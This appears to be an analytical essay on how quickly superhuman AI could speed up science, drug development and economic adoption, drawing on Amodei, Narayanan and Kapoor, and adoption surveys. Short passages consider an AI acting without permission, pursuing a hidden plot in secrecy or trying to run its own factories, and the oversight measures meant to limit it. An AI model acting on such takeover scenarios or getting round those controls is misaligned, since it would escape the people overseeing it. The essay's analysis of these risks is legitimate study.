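Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, tried to put a number on the delay by looking at past inventions. Some famous projects were very quick. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, and Moderna made its first batch of COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus. But these projects built on decades of earlier work. Where engineers had little to build on, Sokolsky found much longer intervals:

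- 27 years of development from the Wright brothers' early work to mass-produced aircraft
- 36 years from the first synthetic messenger RNA to a mass-produced vaccine made with it
- 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb

Sokolsky concluded that an AI, however intelligent, would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies.

The length of these intervals depends heavily on which events mark their start and end. Factories built thousands of aircraft a year during the First World War, little more than a decade after the first flight. The atomic bomb came less than seven years after scientists discovered nuclear fission, the process that powers it, at the end of 1938. One commenter on the post also objected that inventors had little incentive to develop some of these technologies, such as submarines, for much of the time. An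 AI starting today would also begin with what scientists have already discovered, including the existence of atoms.

Sokolsky's post quotes a comment about factories that offers better evidence. Even with all the specialised machinery in place, a new computer chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw materials to finished product. Ten generations of chips, each designed from tests of the last, would therefore take 2.7 to 4.6 years even if the design took no time. The commenter could easily imagine a superintelligence shortening the cycle, but it would first have to design and build faster machines, which also takes time.

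Another reader agreed that an AI would need a lot of trial and error to develop a major new technology, but doubted that its trials would have to be as slow as human ones. This reader thought secrecy might hold an AI back a great deal, while an AI with people's cooperation would significantly speed up research and development. That seems right, and it means that a hidden plot and an open research programme need separate estimates.

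In *Think Twice* (2013), Michael Anissimov had already answered Kelly's argument that experiments on living things run at the speed of living things. He wrote that researchers can still run experiments faster, learn more from each one, run many at once and choose better ones. He described a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. He also suggested making experiments smaller. For example, a physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa.

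Shrinking an experiment saves time with falling weights, since a drop of 50 metres takes 3.2 seconds and a drop of 50 micrometres takes a thousandth of that. But shrinking an experiment would not make a mouse age faster. Anissimov's better reply is that a cure for ageing may not require a complete understanding of the cell, because doctors might only need to repair damage faster than it builds up. Choosing that goal could avoid many of the experiments Kelly had in mind, but researchers would still have to find out at the end whether the treated people live longer.

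Anissimov also pointed to the Second World War, when he thought innovation ran three to four times faster than before, with radar, jet aircraft and general-purpose computers arriving within six years. Money, urgency and more scientists clearly helped, but work on radar and jet engines had begun before the war, so part of the speed-up was in development rather than discovery.

Hardly anyone on either side has estimated how long a particular technology would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes choosing one technology, specifying how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control, and then estimating the time and resources they would need. Epoch AI's staff could think of only one public example of such an analysis, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robots could double within weeks.

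Such estimates can be right long before anyone builds anything. Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's case also supports the doubters, since engineers who had the right equation still needed years of testing to build a working rocket.

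### A century of biology in ten years

Although Amodei counts slow experiments among his five limits, he expects powerful AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He doubts it could fit 100 years into one, because too many animal experiments and new laboratories would have to work the first time.

He argues that a tenfold speed-up is possible because a few enabling discoveries drive most progress, these discoveries often could have been made earlier, and most of them do not depend on one another. The history of CRISPR, his main example, supports some of these claims better than others.

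A few discoveries plausibly matter far more than the rest, because almost every biologist uses tools such as DNA sequencing. But turning a tool into a treatment can take years. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could direct CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators first approved a treatment that uses it, for two inherited blood disorders, in late 2023. With ten such discoveries in 2012 instead of one, patients might have had ten times as many new treatments by 2023, but they would still have waited years for the first.

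The claim that CRISPR came late is partly right. Amodei counts the delay from the 1980s, but in 1987 biologists had only noticed a strange pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. Nobody proved that the repeats protected bacteria against viruses until 2007, and gene editing followed five years later. So biologists spent most of the delay not knowing what the repeats were for.

Better thinking could have shortened that period. The microbiologist Francisco Mojica found the main clue in 2003, when he searched a public database for the stretches of DNA between the repeats and found that some matched the DNA of viruses. Several journals rejected his paper, which was not published until 2005. An AI that checked every new sequence could have found the match as soon as the viral DNA was in the database. It would still have needed experiments to prove what the repeats did, but these could have been quick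 because bacteria can divide in under an hour. Serial time therefore explains little of the delay in discovering CRISPR, but much more of the delay in turning it into a treatment.

Whether discoveries are independent matters because ten years of work can contain only so many steps in a row. CRISPR came at the end of a fairly long chain:

1. Biochemists isolated an enzyme that copies DNA in 1956.
2. Frederick Sanger used such an enzyme to read DNA sequences in 1977.
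3. Kary Mullis invented PCR, a way of making millions of copies of a piece of DNA, in 1983.
4. Laboratories began to publish whole bacterial genomes in 1995, which helped biologists to find the repeats in many species.
5. Researchers turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012.

The chain took 56 years. If each step needs at least two years of laboratory work, a very intelligent AI could complete the chain in ten years, with any number of other chains running in parallel. If each step needs four years, the chain takes twenty, and Amodei's forecast fails for this chain no matter how many AIs work on it. Nobody can map how future discoveries will depend on each other, so his claim that most of them are independent remains a guess.

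Others think Amodei's forecast is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader objected that he seems to assume AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years, though perhaps a hundred times faster. However, when progress is limited by the time taken by steps that must happen one after another, an even smarter AI helps only if it finds a route with fewer or shorter steps.

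Amodei expects clinical trials to become faster because the drugs will be better. Trials are large today mainly because most new drugs help only a little. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. The benefit of a stronger drug also shows sooner in a disease that worsens steadily. His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says took nine months to win approval and should have taken about two.

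COVID-19 was unusually well suited to fast trials because many people were catching it and fell ill within days. Ageing, by contrast, plays out over decades, as Amodei acknowledges. He hopes that AI will develop animal and cell models good enough to replace some human trials.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

The most direct evidence about AI and drug development comes from drugs that AI has helped to design. One of the best documented is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable disease that scars the lungs. AI systems identified a protein called TNIK as a target and then generated a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the team took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug. The project took 30 months from its start to the first human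 tests, according to the developers' own account, *AI Meets IPF*. Getting from a target to human tests often takes three to six years, according to the 2026 review *AI in Drug Discovery*.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported the first trial in patients. It tested three doses and a placebo on 71 people in China for 12 weeks (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*). The main measure of benefit was how much air a patient could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by 98 ml on average in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20 ml in those who took the placebo (AJMC, *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*).

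Both averages are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 11 to 186 ml for the drug and −116 to 76 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the difference between the groups at 119 ml, with an interval of about −11 to 248 ml. The result is encouraging, but with so few patients it could be due to chance. The investigators called for longer and larger trials, and *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review from October 2026, still treats the drug's effectiveness as unconfirmed.

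Larger trials will take longer. In the final trials of nintedanib, an existing drug for the same disease, patients were treated for 52 weeks, according to Wuyts, Kolb and colleagues (2016) in *First Data on Efficacy and Safety of Nintedanib*. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* estimates that the three phases of human trials for cancer drugs last 10.8 years on average. If AI cut the work before those trials from four and a half years to two and a half, the total would fall by 13%, from 15.3 years to 13.3.

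AI could save more time by preventing failures, since a team whose drug fails may have to start again. The evidence differs by phase:

| Trial phase | What it mainly tests | AI-designed drugs that succeeded | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | Whether the drug works | About 40% of 10 | 29% or about 40%, depending on the source |
| Phase 3 | Whether the benefit holds in a large trial | No track record yet | – |

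The phase 1 count, from *Redefining drug discovery*, covers trials completed by the end of 2023. For phase 2, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes the AI figure as comparable to historical rates, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data company PitchBook compares it with an industry average of 29%. Ten trials are too few to settle whether the AI rate is higher than usual, because four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 12% and 74%.

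A gain in phase 1 but not in phase 2 would make sense, because success in phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule, which AI can help design, while success in phase 2 depends on whether the idea about the disease was right. But even the phase 1 gain may not be due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* notes that most of these projects work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

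If the phase 1 gain is real and the other phases stay the same, the share of drugs that get through trials will rise by about two thirds. Boston Consulting Group, which did the original analysis, called the net effect positive but modest, according to ProMarket. Some projects have clearly failed. Recursion reported limited efficacy for REC-994, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug did not work, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the American regulator had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

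These results are weak evidence about superhuman AI, because the drugs that finished phase 2 by 2023 came from much older software. Trial phases run one after another and take years, so most of the evidence on how well the AI of 2026 designs drugs will not arrive until the 2030s.

AI can also shorten the paperwork between trials. Novo Nordisk says that clinical study documents that used to take more than ten weeks now take ten minutes. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* warns that such figures come from companies that use or sell the tools, and that nobody has independently replicated them. Finishing a study report normally takes about 83 days after the data are final, so eliminating that wait would save less than three months per trial.

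### Robots and beginners in the laboratory

Automated laboratories can shorten the time between experiments by working day and night. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where software chose recipes and robots mixed and heated the powders, reported making 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that it had made nothing new. They thought the software had mistaken known, disordered compounds for new, ordered ones. The robots were fast enough, but the interpretation of the results was weak, and better reasoning could improve it.

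A more recent example resembles the furnace calculation. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory in experiments on mixtures that make proteins outside living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of making one protein by about 40%. The work could be done within months because each reaction takes hours, whereas six rounds of two-year mouse experiments would have taken twelve years.

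The time AI saves is hard to estimate when people have already done much of the work. Suppose a company announces that its AI model helped discover a new enzyme, but a university group says it had studied the enzyme for four years and had shared its findings with the model. If the group is right, the discovery is poor evidence that AI can replace years of laboratory work. The model might still have found something in the findings that the group had missed, but no one could judge that without knowing what the group had already worked out.

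Most laboratories still depend on people to do the physical work. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners with practical work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of biology tasks with or without AI models from mid-2025. Both groups could use the internet. About four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with about five in the group without it (6.6%).

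For a typical single task, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. Sceptics can fairly say that AI did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, although such models do well on written biology tests. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, instead of about 77, to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial also did not test experienced technicians, who already have the manual skills and might make better use of an AI's advice.

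## People, institutions and the spread of AI

A drug can pass every trial and still help nobody if regulators have not approved it, patients refuse it or hospitals cannot give it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect delays of this kind to spread the effects of AI over decades. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable and compare its importance to that of electricity, but they dispute that its effects will come suddenly or that people will lose control of it.

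### From invention to ordinary use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods from *innovation*, by which they mean building products with those methods, and from *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into ordinary use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and gives each stage its own measure and obstacles.

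| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding round popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability, and fitting a general model to a particular job |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
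| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and habits |

Developers also return to earlier stages, because they often learn what to fix only when people use the product. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they took more than two decades because each version had to be safe enough before engineers could try it on more roads.

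Adapting a model to a job can take a lot of money as well as time. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that the economy will need an enormous amount of this customisation, which pays only if enough businesses share the cost. Suppose it costs $300,000 to adapt a model to a trade and saves each workshop $5,000 a year. One workshop would need sixty years to recover the cost, while 200 workshops together would save $1 million a year. A more capable model might need less adapting, so better AI could shrink this obstacle.

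### Why high stakes slow things down

Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as by predicting crime or child mistreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to safety concerns, because it is hard to predict how a complicated model will behave in conditions that its testers did not try.

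One example is a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That input predicts sepsis very well in old records, because doctors give antibiotics to patients they think have sepsis, but it is useless for warning a doctor who has not yet noticed anything.

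A superhuman AI would surely have spotted this mistake, so the case is weak evidence about what such an AI could do, though it is better evidence about how a hospital will treat new tools. The managers saw good test results for a tool that did not work, so they have reason to demand a local trial of the next one. Even if the next tool is superb, they need some way to find out how good it is.

### Passing the exam and doing the job

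GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which would-be lawyers have to pass. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very weak evidence of whether it could practise law. The exam mostly tests the ability to recall and apply legal knowledge, which language models do well. It is easy to test whether AI can sort legal requests by area of law, because there are right answers, but automating that task would not change the profession much. AI that wrote good court filings would change it more, but that ability is harder to test because reasonable lawyers disagree about what makes a filing good. They conclude that people who judge AI by benchmarks will keep overestimating its usefulness.

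That was a fair warning about GPT-4. It applies less to a system that is superhuman at all cognitive tasks, including drafting filings, though recognising good work would still be a problem.

Radiology suggests that AI may not take over a job even if it does the work well. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would read scans better within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and does not think the profession has lasted because of some skill at which radiologists still beat AI. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for mistakes. AI could take on some of those duties, but people will keep the legal responsibility until the law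 changes.

### Forty years of electric factories

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David, on whom Narayanan and Kapoor rely, found that electricity made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly forty years afterward. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and a little over half by the early 1920s.

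A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity saved little because they replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Firms also had to train workers differently and give them more freedom, and they learned how by trial and error.

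Productivity here means output per unit of labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year in the first two decades of the twentieth century and by about 5% a year in the 1920s. David estimated that the spread of electric motors could account for roughly half of the acceleration. Ten years of growth at 5% a year lets factories produce 63% more from the same inputs, compared with about 10% more at 1% a year.

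Greater intelligence would have removed only some of the causes of the delay. A clever enough engineer could have designed the new factory in 1890. But power was expensive until the utilities grew, and owners did not want to scrap buildings that still made money. AI has an easier start in this respect, because most offices already have the computers and internet connection it needs.

The length of the delay also depends on where one starts counting, as with Sokolsky's list of inventions. The wait was about forty years counted from 1882, when Edison's station lit a small part of Manhattan, but about twenty counted from 1900, when factories had begun to buy motors. Counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the same delays would end in 2062 or 2042. Either date would disappoint people who expect a transformed economy by 2030. Electrification also shows that a technology can look unimportant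 in the statistics for decades and then change an industry within ten years.

### Forbidden, unwanted or unusable

"Society will slow it down" can mean that a rule forbids something, that people do not want it, or that organisations are not yet able to use it. A superhuman AI would have a different chance of overcoming each of these obstacles.

Medicines are the usual example of delay caused by regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to finish a standard review within ten months of accepting an application, and an urgent one within six. It can move much faster in an emergency, as it did in December 2020, when it authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after the companies applied. AI could help to write and check applications, which could make reviews much shorter.

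Most of the delay, however, comes from the trials that the regulator requires. If the government abolished the requirement, companies could sell drugs years earlier, but doctors would not know which ones worked. Sceptics therefore should not count slow trials and slow regulators as two delays, because the two mostly overlap.

People can refuse a finished product, as Austria did with nuclear power. It completed a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf in the 1970s, but 50.5% of voters rejected it in a referendum in November 1978, and it never produced any nuclear power. Parliament then banned nuclear power plants. The engineers had already done all the thinking needed to run the station. A superhuman engineer could have offered a safer design, which might have won over people who feared an accident but not those who objected to the waste. However, the margin was fewer than 30,000 votes, so a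 campaign with the persuasive skill that AI has since shown might have reversed the result, unless the opponents had the same help.

Air traffic control is an example of an organisation that struggles to change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes it as stuck with technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks have become obvious. Hardly anyone wants it to stay that way. But its operators have to replace the system while it keeps planes apart, and airports, airlines and controllers have to change together. Even if somebody delivered perfect software tomorrow, the agency in charge would still have to test it, train thousands of people and run the old and new systems side by side. AI could speed up the testing and training, but it could not make the agency decide to replace the system.

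### How many businesses use AI

The best figures on adoption come from the U.S. Census Bureau, which sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The results depend heavily on how the question is worded, and Willison (2026) traced the changes in wording in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks to produce goods or services. It then began asking about use in any business function, so a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot now counts. In October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and added a note that this is the new name for AI.

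*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by Kent Applied, a consultancy that tabulates the survey results, puts healthcare's AI use at 17.3% in mid-November 2025, in the first survey with the broader question. The share was 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. With the new name, it was 24.2% and then 25.0%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) similarly gives 17 to 20% from December to early May.

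From November to early October, the share of American businesses using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in 46 weeks, or about 8 points a year. At that rate, half of them would be using AI around the end of 2029. New technologies rarely spread at a constant rate, so this projection only illustrates the current speed. AI is spreading much faster than electrification did in its early years in factories, though using AI once in two weeks requires far less of a firm than replacing its machinery.

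Businesses have also become good at predicting their own use of AI. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison, reported by TechInformed, found that in late 2023 the share of businesses using AI grew about half as fast as they had expected six months earlier. But of those asked at the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similarly close match in the first half of 2025. So far, new models have not caused a sudden rise in use that firms failed to predict.

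Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. According to Willison's chart, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the six surveys up to early October, compared with 21 to 24% of those with fewer than 50. The share of firms that use AI therefore understates the share of people who work at one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, puts adoption at 18% of firms, but 32% when it weights firms by number of employees.

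Surveys of individuals give even higher figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of people said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some probably use it without their employer knowing, or without the manager who fills in the Census form counting it as use by the business. The highest figure, 86%, comes from a survey of small businesses that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

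| Who was asked | What counted as use | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees | Any business function in the last two weeks | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | Same | Same | 32% |
| Individuals | Generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| Former participants in the Goldman Sachs programme | The business uses AI | Aug 2026 | 86% |

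Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most, so the last figure is a poor guide to small businesses in general. Even among these owners, only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

Health care shows why it matters what people use AI for. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in high-stakes fields like this one, yet 27.6% of health care businesses were using it in early October, which was above the average for all businesses. They reply in the guide that most tasks in such fields are mundane. Most American doctors say they use AI, but that includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

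### Consumers move faster

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a widely shared chart compares this with the much slower growth of Netflix, Facebook and others. Narayanan and Kapoor call the chart misleading because social networks are of little use until a user's friends join, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. They add that ChatGPT took about another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. Growth later sped up, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, which is hard to explain by people trying ChatGPT once out of curiosity.

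Narayanan and Kapoor make a better point when they distinguish access from use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of ChatGPT's non-paying users chose one on a given day, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Among subscribers to the cheaper paid plan, the figure was 7%. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began switching to a thinking model automatically for questions that needed it. This example gives both sides some support. Most users went months without using a better model, but the obstacle turned out to be having to choose it from a menu, and a product change removed that step without requiring anyone to learn anything.

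How much people use AI also matters. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but according to the study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%, which implies that AI made those hours 25% more productive. Even if a better AI had doubled output in those hours, the whole economy would have gained at most 3.5%. Using existing AI for more work would have mattered more. These figures are two years old, and both the models and how people use them have changed since.

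### Profits and productivity

In yearly surveys by the consultancy McKinsey, a large majority of firms say they use AI, but far fewer report any effect on operating profit. The surveys are only weak evidence that firms are adopting AI without results. McKinsey sells advice on how to get more out of AI, and the answers are managers' own estimates, which nobody checks against the accounts. The number of firms reporting an effect also does not show how large the gains are, because an effect of any size counts.

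Small businesses report similar results. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 44% called the financial effect of AI positive and 27% had seen none so far. Revenue grew in 2025 for 68% of frequent users and 37% of those who rarely or never used AI. PYMNTS rightly warns that AI may not have caused the growth, because a growing business may have more money and more reason to try new tools. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of the owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce.

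National statistics show no transformation either. In a 2026 essay discussed in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, the journalist Derek Thompson found average growth in the American economy, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures count against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026. They are weak evidence about smaller effects, because American productivity growth often changes by more than a percentage point from one year to the next, enough to hide the gains that studies of AI use suggest. They also don't rule out a later transformation, since electricity would have looked equally unimpressive in 1910.

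### Ways round slow institutions

AI can advise people on how to use it, whereas factory owners had to work out for themselves how to rearrange their machines around electric motors. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, suggests that AI might also adapt itself to the job, where earlier technologies required people to redesign the job. An AI worker that reads the company's files, joins its meetings and uses its existing software would need far less reorganisation than a new machine. This is a strong reply to the argument that learning and customisation will cause delays, but it would not overcome a ban. Today's AI is also still far from adapting itself in this way. OpenAI, for example, sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to get its systems working.

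New firms can also replace those that refuse to change. Newman mentions Uber, which disregarded taxi laws and grew faster than the companies that obeyed them. If firms built around AI held 1% of a market and doubled their share each year, they would have 64% after six years, even if no old firm changed. Replacement can happen quickly where starting a company is easy, as in software or marketing. It is much slower where a newcomer needs a licence, a hospital or a power station, and it is impossible in air traffic control, where nobody can set up a rival system over the same airports.

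Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company can succeed for long by ignoring safety. They compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo was the most careful and is ahead. Cruise and Uber took more risks, and Cruise later lost its licence while Uber sold its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample, however, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company. The comparison also depends on a regulator that could take a licence away.

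States have no such regulator above them. A government that fears a rival's AI may loosen its own rules, or let its armed forces use systems that a hospital would reject. The essay does not address this because it explicitly excludes military AI. Competition could also speed up medicine. If one country let patients try promising drugs years earlier, its results would give other countries evidence they had not been willing to collect themselves. But its patients would bear the risks, and a scandal there could make regulators elsewhere more cautious.

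### An AI that does not ask

None of this slows an AI that acts without permission, or a criminal who uses one. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case about misuse therefore depends on whether new capabilities help attackers more than defenders. They want governments to invest in resilience, for example by strengthening defences throughout society, instead of trying to prevent access to powerful AI. Thompson accepts their account of the labour market but rejects their account of the risks, and the two positions are consistent.

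Slow adoption may even help attackers, because a hospital might take five years to install better security software while a criminal installs better hacking software in a week. Institutions offer somewhat better protection against more extreme dangers, such as an AI trying to run its own factories, because the AI would need land, machines and electricity, which people own and guard.

The essay's general reason for optimism is a distinction between intelligence and *power*, the ability to change one's surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Barak and Edelman, attribute humanity's growing power to knowledge and tools, not better brains. They infer that society can let AI become more capable while limiting its power. They propose giving each system access only to what its task needs, monitoring it, and building in switches that stop it when it crosses a set limit. They also think AI will rarely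 be much better than people who have AI to help them. For example, they predict that it won't be much better at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, objects that the claim that people with AI help can keep up with AI is nearly true by definition. If the AI does all the work and a person signs it, any improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the pair. The reply considers it more useful to ask whether the person still contributes anything, and in chess people have not for years. It also argues that tools are themselves a product of intelligence. Powerful people are seldom the cleverest, but they hire clever people, and an AI could do that too.

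Neither argument shows how much power a capable AI would get, which depends largely on what people choose to connect it to. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view is partly a recommendation, and they expect businesses to keep control because unreliable AI loses money. This incentive weakens as AI becomes more reliable, because checking its work then costs more than letting its mistakes through.

### What "normal" means

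Many readers took the title "AI as Normal Technology" to mean that AI is nothing special. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. They say "AI as Technology" would have been more accurate but would not have shown which view they opposed. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, praised the label as a slogan and predicted that people would misread it.

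Narayanan and Kapoor also restated their thesis. A long chain of causes connects a more capable AI to an effect on society, and many of the limits along it lie outside the AI, which cannot remove them by improving its own design. They admit that this sounds almost tautological. Few people would deny it. Amodei lists outside limits too, and he still expects a century of progress in biology in ten years. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor over their estimate that the effects will take decades, which does not follow from the chain of causes and needs separate evidence. They acknowledge in a footnote that the whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

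The critic grants that people who expect slow adoption are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035 than people who expect it to be unrecognisable. But the critic argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. Electricity may be the wrong comparison, because earlier inventions gave human minds better tools, whereas AI does some of the thinking itself. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that people who write about human-level AI expect it to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

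The electricity comparison works best for jobs where AI remains a tool that organisations have to learn to use. It works less well if they can hire an AI much as they hire a person, because they already know how to recruit staff, assign work and judge the results.
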